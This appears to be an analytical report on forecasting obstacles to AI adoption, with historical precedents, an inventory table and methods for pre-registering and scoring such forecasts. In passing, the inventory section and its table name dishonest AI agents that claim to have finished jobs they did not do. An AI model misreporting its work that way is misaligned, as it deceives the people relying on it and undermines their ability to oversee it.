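The nearest precedent is Europe's halt on approving genetically modified crops. It lasted six years, and most European countries still didn't grow the crops two decades later. The halt was easier to enforce than the school restrictions on AI, because fields of maize are visible and students can use a chatbot at home. The school restrictions will therefore delay lessons designed around AI more than they delay students' use of it.

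### Clinical trials and other physical work

Some steps cannot be sped up. A trial that measures how many patients are alive after five years takes five years, no matter who designed the drug. Finding drugs faster therefore shortens the whole process only a little, as in the biotechnology case.

Narayanan and Kapoor extend this to any knowledge that requires experiments on people or organisations, from drug tests to economic policy, because society limits how fast anyone may run such experiments. AI Futures Project answers that learning has no fixed speed. Teenagers learn to drive in months, while driverless cars needed decades, so future models might also learn from far less data.

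The reply is persuasive for driving, where a model that learns more from each mile needs fewer miles. It is weaker for medicine. Learning more from each patient might reduce the number of patients needed, but trials would still have to last long enough for the drug to work. AI could help far more by choosing better drug candidates. If one in five drugs succeeded in trials instead of one in ten, companies would get twice as many drugs from the same number of trials. Biotechnology's promoters also hoped for better candidates, but they were disappointed by those that acted on poorly understood proteins.

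Laboratory work also takes practical skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues gave AI help to some of 153 novices in a real laboratory and found no significant difference in how many completed a core set of tasks. Today's models are much stronger, so this result is weak evidence of how much they would help. AI Futures Project itself expects more barriers where AI needs robots or rebuilt factories.

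### Whether AI can remove its own obstacles

If AI can do much of the work of installing itself, past cases will make the obstacles to adopting it look larger than they are. People had to redesign factories for electric motors and build ports for shipping containers, because those technologies could not do that work themselves. Computers helped to write their own software, but people still had to specify it.

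Some evidence suggests that it can. In McKinsey's survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents. A firm that can cheaply write its own software to connect two old systems does not have to wait for a supplier to do it.

Other evidence suggests that people still do most of this work. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI was sending engineers to customers such as John Deere to help them use its models. The share of large organisations scaling agents also rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22 per cent. If AI handled its own installation, small firms without technical staff should have gained the most. The survey closed in June 2026, before the strongest current models came out, so next year's figure for small firms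 will be a better test.

AI is likely to help most with technical obstacles, such as updating old software. It can do less about obstacles that require people's agreement. The AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligent system could persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape, but people may trust a regulator less if they learn that an AI company's product persuaded it. Nobody has yet shown AI shortening a clinical trial or persuading a town that voted against a data centre to accept one.

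### The ten entries and their precedents

The delays in the table are rough judgements, based partly on how long the closest precedents lasted.

| Obstacle | Sectors most affected | Expected delay | What would remove it | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable or dishonest work | Finance, engineering, research | Large, but fading within about three years | Low rates of cheating in ordinary use | Driverless software for the unreliability, none for the dishonesty |
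| Reorganising work | Most large organisations | Large, 5 to 15 years | New firms that organise around AI from the start | Electric motors and business computers |
| Old software and scattered data | Banks, hospitals, government | Moderate, 3 to 10 years | AI that rewrites old systems, and clear rights to use data | Punch-card systems |
| Checking and oversight | Law, medicine, research | Large, for as long as people must check each result | Reliable automatic checks | Proving that driverless cars are safe |
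| Liability and regulation | Medicine, law, finance | Moderate, with sudden stops of months or years | Clear rules and a good safety record | Biotechnology and driverless cars |
| Security | Firms with confidential records | Moderate, 2 to 5 years | Agents that resist attacks and need less access | Fears of hacked cars, a false alarm so far |
| Computing and power | Heavy users, such as software firms | Moderate, 2 to 5 years | More data centres or more efficient models | Costly electricity before 1914 |
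| Local opposition | Data centres | Small, one or two years per project, unless states join in | Other sites and lower bills for neighbours | The ban at Tilbury |
| Institutional bans | Schools | Large in lessons, 3 to 6 years | Trials that show how AI helps pupils | Modified crops in Europe |
| Physical and clinical steps | Drugs, construction, manufacturing | Large, 10 years or more for drugs | Better choice of candidates, earlier signs of success | Biotechnology |

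Security, computing and old software are the obstacles most likely to prove false alarms, since suppliers can make money by removing them. They still belong on the list because anyone planning for the next two years needs to account for temporary obstacles too, and nobody can be sure in advance which obstacles will last.

Dishonest AI agents, which report that they have done a job when they have not, are an obstacle with no real precedent. Earlier technologies had different problems, such as lathes that broke and software that arrived late. Forecasters should therefore be least confident about this entry in the inventory.

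### Causes missing from the list

If the inventory did as well as the pooled lists from the five cases, about six of its ten obstacles would turn out to matter, and these would make up about 73 per cent of the frictions. The inventory would miss roughly two others.

One candidate, already visible in the surveys, is that firms may not know what AI could do for them. Among the North Carolina firms with no plans to use AI, 63 per cent said that it did not apply to their business, far more than gave any other reason. Some, such as a roofing company, may well be right, in which case nothing is delaying them. But about 22 per cent said they lacked knowledge of AI, and some of the others may not realise that it could help them, just as the owners of steam-driven factories did not think they needed electric motors on every machine.

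Finance, a lasting friction in biotechnology, is another obstacle. Fortune reports that Anthropic alone has disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. If investors lost confidence, projects would stop for reasons that have little to do with the technology.

Most of the obstacles that forecasters missed in the past cases involved people they had not thought to ask, such as dockworkers and fire crews. San Francisco's fire chief, for example, could have told engineers in 2016 how her crews work around a parked car. For AI, these people might be insurers who refuse to cover an agent's mistakes, or experienced staff who stop training juniors. Both are guesses, so the inventory should keep an entry open for other obstacles that turn up, and record the date when someone first described each one.

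## How to register the inventory and check it

Kapoor's *In 2025, AI Adoption Will Continue to Lag Innovation* predicted that the adoption of AI "will be far slower" than forecasts of an economic revolution implied. Nobody could score that prediction on its own, because it gives no rate or date. Two people could look at the same survey in 2030 and disagree about whether it had come true.

Pre-registration settles most such arguments in advance. Researchers publish an inventory's predictions, and the rules for judging them, before anyone knows the outcome.

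### Five steps

1. Freeze the list and publish it with a date that the authors cannot alter.
2. Give each entry an indicator, a data source, a threshold, a date and a probability.
3. Name judges who did not write the list.
4. Log every revision with its date, and leave the original text in place.
5. Score the list at fixed intervals, such as every January.

A public archive can supply the date. The authors can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file. Changing even a comma in the file changes the string, so anyone can check later that the list has not changed.

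Outsiders should test the wording before the list is frozen. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a regular survey of AI experts. The researchers dropped a question about the use of AI in classrooms because people had read it in opposite ways, despite extensive vetting. Careful wording can also cover unintended cases. *Mantic Monday* discusses a bet on whether Iran's supreme leader would be "out of power", which the rules defined to include being prevented from fulfilling his duties. Read literally, that definition might include being stuck in a lift for half an hour.

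Thresholds should be absolute numbers, because baselines can be revised. Murphy and colleagues told their panel that AI assisted 2 per cent of American work hours in 2024, but a later version of the study behind that figure implied 4.1 per cent. A prediction that the share would triple would have meant 6 per cent at first and more than 12 per cent after the revision. Each entry also needs a fallback source in case the main one closes or changes its question, as the Census Bureau's survey did in October.

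If the rules are vague, someone has to invent a test later. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, a trader asked the creator of one question how they would decide whether AI could do "everything taught by a CS degree". The creator chose an established consensus that AI could fully replace a junior software engineer, which is a different and probably harder test.

Murphy and colleagues showed forecasters a wrong total for the number of blue-collar jobs. They handled the mistake well, keeping the wrong number in the published table and putting the right one in a footnote. Corrections to outcomes need to be just as visible. For example, an edit note in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* records that one test result changed from 66.3 to 72.6 per cent after publication. Without such notes, authors could improve their record by quietly changing either the prediction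 or the result.

### From a worry to a prediction

Take again the worry that hospitals will be slow to trust AI with X-rays. All the figures in this example are invented.

Adoption can only be called slow in comparison with something. Suppose that in 2026 AI reports 2 per cent of chest X-rays without a radiologist reading the image, and that this share has been doubling every year. An informed promoter might expect the doubling to continue, which would bring the share to 4 per cent in 2027, 8 per cent in 2028 and 16 per cent in 2029. The authors expect much less, because most states require a radiologist to read every image. They set the threshold for "slow" at 8 per cent in 2029. A share below that would put hospitals more than a year behind the promoters' trend.

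| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Obstacle | A radiologist must read every image |
| Mechanism | The hospital buys the software but still pays for the radiologist's time |
| Users affected | American hospitals that take chest X-rays |
| Indicator | Share of chest X-rays that AI reports alone |
| Data source | Annual survey of 400 hospitals, or insurers' payment records if the survey stops |
| Threshold and date | Below 8 per cent for 2029, as published by 30 June 2030 |
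| Probability | 80 per cent |
| What would remove it | States accept reports that no radiologist has read |
| Judges | A radiologist, a hospital accountant and a statistician, all named |

A low share would show that hospitals were late, but not why. A further prediction therefore concerns the cause: if at least five states drop the requirement by the end of 2027, the share in those states in 2029 will be at least 5 percentage points higher than elsewhere. This prediction is given a probability of 65 per cent.

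The record should also include the promoters' trend, because otherwise a later judge would have to guess what people had expected. Promoters have already been wrong about radiology once. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September and counted four as misses, including one that radiologists would become obsolete. The website picks the "loudest" predictions, so its results are weak evidence about quieter forecasters.

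### Scoring three entries

The Brier score for one prediction is

(probability – outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it did not. The score for a list is the average, and lower is better. Somebody who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

The Brier score squares the error, which encourages forecasters to be honest. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting site Metaculus describes a simpler rule that lacks this incentive. The score is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, and higher is better. Under that rule, someone who believes an event is 70 per cent likely can expect to score 0.58 by saying so and 0.70 by claiming to be certain. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the same person can expect 0.21 by being honest and 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

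The table shows scores for the X-ray prediction and two others, again with invented figures. A rival forecast gives every prediction a probability of 60 per cent, the base rate at which named obstacles proved to be frictions in the five historical cases.

| Prediction | Inventory | Base rate | Came true? | Inventory's score | Base-rate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone reports fewer than 8% of chest X-rays | 80% | 60% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.16 |
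| Security worries keep most banks from letting agents make payments | 20% | 60% | No | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Local opposition delays a quarter of new data centres by a year | 30% | 60% | Yes | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Average | | | | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The inventory scored better than its rival, although it was badly wrong about data centres. If the banks had also held back, the rival would have scored better, with 0.16 against the inventory's 0.39.

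Ten predictions are still too few. If a perfectly calibrated inventory assigns 70 per cent to every prediction and its rival assigns 50 per cent, the inventory would lose about 15 per cent of the time over ten independent predictions and tie another 20 per cent. It would need about 84 predictions before its expected lead was twice the typical chance variation. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a real example. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by 0.26 points per question, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time.

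An inventory of ten obstacles could produce 90 predictions if it covered three sectors and three years for each obstacle. The predictions wouldn't be independent, since one much better model in 2028 could make dozens of them wrong at once, but they would still be more informative than ten predictions.

Scoring every year also gives credit for being early. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) note that the usual measures of accuracy don't fully capture the time dimension of foresight. Suppose an obstacle proves real after one forecaster put its probability at 80 per cent in each of four years, and another put it at 50 per cent for three years and 90 per cent in the last. On the final forecasts alone, the second forecaster has the lower squared error, 0.01 against 0.04. Averaged over the four years, the first does better, with 0.04 against 0.19. The average is fairer because a planner needed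 the warning in the first year.

### Easy entries and missing ones

Authors can improve a Brier score by adding predictions that nobody doubts. Adding seven predictions at 99 per cent, such as "drug trials will still take more than a month", to the three entries in the table would lower the average from 0.19 to 0.06. Comparing this score with the base-rate rival's would not reveal the padding, because the rival would assign 60 per cent to the added predictions as well.

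AI forecasters would be a stronger rival for the inventory. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions. On the day the compilers freeze the list, they could ask several AI forecasters for probabilities on the same predictions. The AI forecasters would also give the trials 99 per cent, so the inventory would gain no credit for these easy entries.

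The Brier score also doesn't account for obstacles missing from the inventory. In the five historical cases, the omissions were often the most interesting part, so the inventory should also be scored on precision and recall.

| List | Obstacles counted | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten chosen obstacles | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 60% | 75% |
| Everything anyone has suggested | 40 | 8 | 32 | 0 | 20% | 100% |
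| The same 40, counting only those given at least 50% | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 67% | 75% |

The list of every possible obstacle has perfect recall, but four out of five of its warnings are false. Giving each entry a probability solves this problem, because it shows which obstacles the people who wrote the list took seriously. A long list is harmless if most of its entries have low probabilities.

The count of misses will be fair only if someone who hasn't read the inventory draws up the list of frictions. Judges who have read it will tend to look for evidence about its entries and may never think of something it omits, such as the fire crews.

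### Whether an obstacle delayed anything

The hardest problem is that an obstacle can be real without slowing a technology's spread. Paperwork for containers was as cumbersome as Kay and Pemberton feared, but containers took over anyway. A town can reject a data centre, and the developer can still build it on time in the next county. The judges can't see how AI would have spread without a given obstacle, so they need indirect evidence of its effect.

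It is usually best to start by comparing users who face the obstacle with users who don't. New York City's ban on AI covers middle schools but not high schools. Suppose AI is used in 10 per cent of eighth-grade lessons and 30 per cent of ninth-grade lessons there, compared with 22 and 32 per cent in a city without a ban. Older pupils get more AI in both cities, but the gap is 20 points in New York and 10 in the other city. The ban would then explain about 10 points of New York's gap.

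That conclusion holds only if the two cities would otherwise have had the same gap. New York's gap might have been 20 points before the ban, and no one can collect pre-ban figures afterwards. Whoever registers an inventory therefore has to start recording its indicators on the day of registration, including for users they expect to be unaffected.

Comparisons between places also mislead when an obstacle moves activity from one to the other. If the ban at Tilbury sent ten ships to Antwerp, the difference between the ports changed by twenty ships, even though every container still crossed the ocean. For such obstacles, including local votes against data centres, the judges should also look at national totals.

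Another test is whether use grows faster after the obstacle disappears. Electrification sped up after utility rates fell, which supports Louis Bell's warning about costly power. But a war, rising wages and a building boom followed within a few years and may have contributed. Governments and firms also tend to remove obstacles when many people already want to use the technology, so use might have jumped at about that time anyway.

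An obstacle may have mattered even if removing it changes nothing. Suppose hospitals can't let AI read X-rays on its own, both because the law forbids it and because their image archives are incompatible with the software. Changing the law would have no effect until someone fixed the archives. A judge who looked only at the change in the law would wrongly call the legal obstacle a false alarm.

Researchers can also ask adopters what held them back. The answers are the easiest evidence to collect but probably the weakest, because they depend heavily on who asks and how.

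| Survey | Leading obstacle | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zapier | Connecting AI to existing systems | 78% |
| AI, Data & Analytics Network | Data quality and availability | 52% |
| Lab Manager | Culture and managing change | 93% |
| Gallagher | Lack of skills, level with ethical concerns | 30% |

Zapier sells software that connects other software, so it has a commercial interest in its 2025 finding. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Data quality & availability top list of AI adoption barriers* comes from an organisation for data professionals. Lab Manager reports a 2026 survey of data and AI executives at large companies, who may find it easier to blame their colleagues' culture than their own systems. Gallagher's *Barriers to AI adoption* let respondents choose any number of ten obstacles, and between 18 and 30 per cent chose each one. A forecaster who had named any of the ten could therefore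 cite the survey as proof.

Researchers would do better to ask what a firm would do within a year if the obstacle vanished. They could then go back to firms where it did vanish and check whether those firms had done it.

Each kind of evidence can be wrong in its own way, so the judges could require support from two kinds before counting an obstacle as a friction. They also need a separate verdict for obstacles that were present but caused no measurable delay. Otherwise they'll have to classify these as hits or false alarms, and each judge will do it differently.

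### Decoys, conditions and warnings that work

Lenient judges can make any inventory look good. To detect this, the forecasters can mix in decoys, which are plausible obstacles they don't expect to matter, and have the judges assess the whole list without knowing which entries are decoys. If the judges find that six of ten real entries and three of five decoys slowed AI, the forecasters have shown no ability to pick obstacles. If the judges accept the same six real entries but only one of the five decoys, the result is more impressive.

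Publishing fake warnings would mislead anyone who used the inventory for planning. The authors can avoid this by choosing as decoys obstacles that other people have raised, such as patents or antitrust law, and publishing them with honest probabilities of 10 or 15 per cent. The judges then work from a copy without the probabilities. Two or three decoys would prove little, because a decoy may turn out to matter, in which case the authors were wrong and the judges were right.

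Conditional predictions show how much difference an obstacle is expected to make. For example, the X-ray entry might put AI's chance of reaching the threshold at 15 per cent if most states keep the requirement and 55 per cent if most drop it. With a one-in-eight chance that most states drop it, the overall chance is 20 per cent, which is consistent with the original entry's 80 per cent chance that AI misses the threshold.

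Only one of the two conditions can occur. If most states keep the requirement, nobody will find out whether 55 per cent was sensible. The 40-point gap also reflects more than the requirement's effect, because states are more likely to drop it if AI has become very good at reading X-rays, and hospitals would then want AI more anyway. The prediction about five states is more useful, because hospitals with and without the requirement could be compared over the same period. Alexander lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters, so those forecasters probably won't be much help here.

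Conditions also help when a warning prompts someone to remove the obstacle. An engineer warning in 1920 about Britain's incompatible electricity supplies could have added "unless Parliament imposes a common frequency by 1925". Parliament acted a year too late, so the prediction would have stood. Had it acted in time, the judges would have cancelled the prediction instead of recording a false alarm. The entry must name the action and the deadline beforehand. Otherwise the authors could excuse any failed warning by citing some action taken after it.

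### The Manifold market on bottlenecks

People have already tried to forecast obstacles to AI in public. Manifold's *Notable bottlenecks to AI adoption by end of 2025* listed 14 options. Traders bought shares in each, and the price gave a rough probability. At one point reliability and accuracy stood at 72 per cent, people's limited ability to adapt at 53, technical infrastructure at 45, and human resistance and "No bottlenecks" at 23 each.

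The market had a deadline, public probabilities and a record of how they changed, and anyone who disagreed could bet against them. Its weakness was the settlement rule, under which an option would win if a survey or report from a reputable organisation, published in 2025, identified it as the bottleneck. One trader bet against the cost option, assuming that only one "primary" bottleneck could win. The creator replied that several could, if different reports named different ones.

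A generous judge could use one report to settle several options. S&P Global (2025), for example, identified skills shortages, a lack of targeted uses, user rejection and poor accuracy as core challenges, which could settle the options on talent, human resistance and reliability. The 14 prices added up to 487 per cent, so traders together expected about five winners.

The traders were therefore forecasting what consultants would write. An obstacle could win even if it hadn't delayed any firm, and a real one could lose because no survey had listed it as an answer. The market also had only about 16 traders, who bet small amounts of play money.

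Manifold's *What will be the main constraint to AI development in 2028* takes the opposite approach and allows only one option to win. A poll of Manifold's users will choose it in early 2029, and the voters may include people who have bet on the result. A single answer is also wrong for obstacles that work together, like the law and the image archives.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

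The most serious attempt so far is a panel from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a two-year grant of $1,071,000 to create the panel. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations, along with 60 "superforecasters", who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The experts answer five or six questions in most months and can earn $2,000 a year.

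The panel built its list of obstacles in two stages. In the first, it asked members to describe in their own words what would hold AI back, and offered ten $200 prizes for the best reasoning. It told members they would be likely to win by naming an important barrier that few others had mentioned but many would accept on reflection. This is a good idea because it pays people to look for the kind of obstacle that past forecasters missed.

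The institute then grouped the answers into nine barriers, each with a short description of its mechanism. Members forecast what share of the expert panel would say at the end of 2030 that each barrier had significantly slowed adoption.

| Barrier | Experts' median forecast of the share who will agree |
|---|---|
| Unreliability; difficulty of integration | 40% |
| Poor data; regulation; cultural resistance | 30–35% |
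| Cost; too few uses; lack of AI skills; backlash against social harms | 20–25% |

These answers are the shares of the panel that members expect to agree, not probabilities that the barriers will matter. A member who is sure that 40 per cent will agree gives the same answer as one who thinks 10 and 70 per cent equally likely. A forecast of the chance that more than half will agree would be easier to score.

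The judges will come from the same panel, or one like it, and they will see the list that earlier members wrote. They can agree or disagree with each barrier but can't add one, so the question can measure precision but not recall. The question also covers AI adoption as a whole, so a member who thinks regulation stopped adoption in hospitals but not in software firms has to give one answer for both.

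The judges must decide whether each barrier slowed adoption "relative to popular expectations" in 2025, but the question doesn't define those expectations. The judges could use the panel's own forecasts for some of them. In 2025 its median expert expected AI to assist 18 per cent of American work hours by 2030. If the true figure is 12 per cent, the judges will at least have a shortfall that the barriers might explain.

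The institute resolves most of its other questions with published data. When there are none, it asks at least three specialists from outside the panel, which is close to the independent judging that an inventory needs. For questions that no data can settle, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes testing forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgements. This rewards careful thought about what informed people believe, but it could also have rewarded the engineers of 1904 even though they shared the mistake of overlooking old factories.

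The panel also revisits earlier questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first time it repeated a question, which was about AI's effect on society by 2040. If the institute asked about the nine barriers again every year, it could see when experts changed their minds and compare those dates with new evidence.

The results of an earlier tournament can help decide who should supply the probabilities. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI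 will progress in 2026* found that forecasts for 2025 were about right on test scores but too low on AI companies' revenue. People who underestimate how fast AI improves and sells will probably overestimate how long some obstacles last.

### Lists of questions

Writing good questions is a large part of the work, and some people have done it without collecting any forecasts. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a long list from 2023 commissioned by Open Philanthropy, sorts its questions by what someone could do with them. Some suit a forecasting tournament, others need a research project or a new dataset, and others are worded as forecasts but may be impossible to resolve. An inventory could use the same labels. An obstacle that nobody can measure yet, such as experienced staff who stop training juniors, could stay in the inventory with a note about what data would make it testable.

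The list also defines its measures carefully. For example, it measures how much labour AI has automated by how many fewer hours people would need in a later year to produce what they produced in 2023, or close substitutes. Questions with no ready source would go to a proposed "resolution council" for a considered judgement.

Most of the questions are about AI's abilities, its risks and the companies that build it, and few concern obstacles to using it. The closest is about what share of all work hours people will spend overseeing AI. That share would rise if checking became slower, but also if people used AI more. If people work a million hours with AI and spend 200,000 of them on checking, doubling their use would raise checking to 400,000 hours even if it became no harder. The share of AI-assisted time spent on checking would stay at 20 per cent, so an inventory should track that instead.
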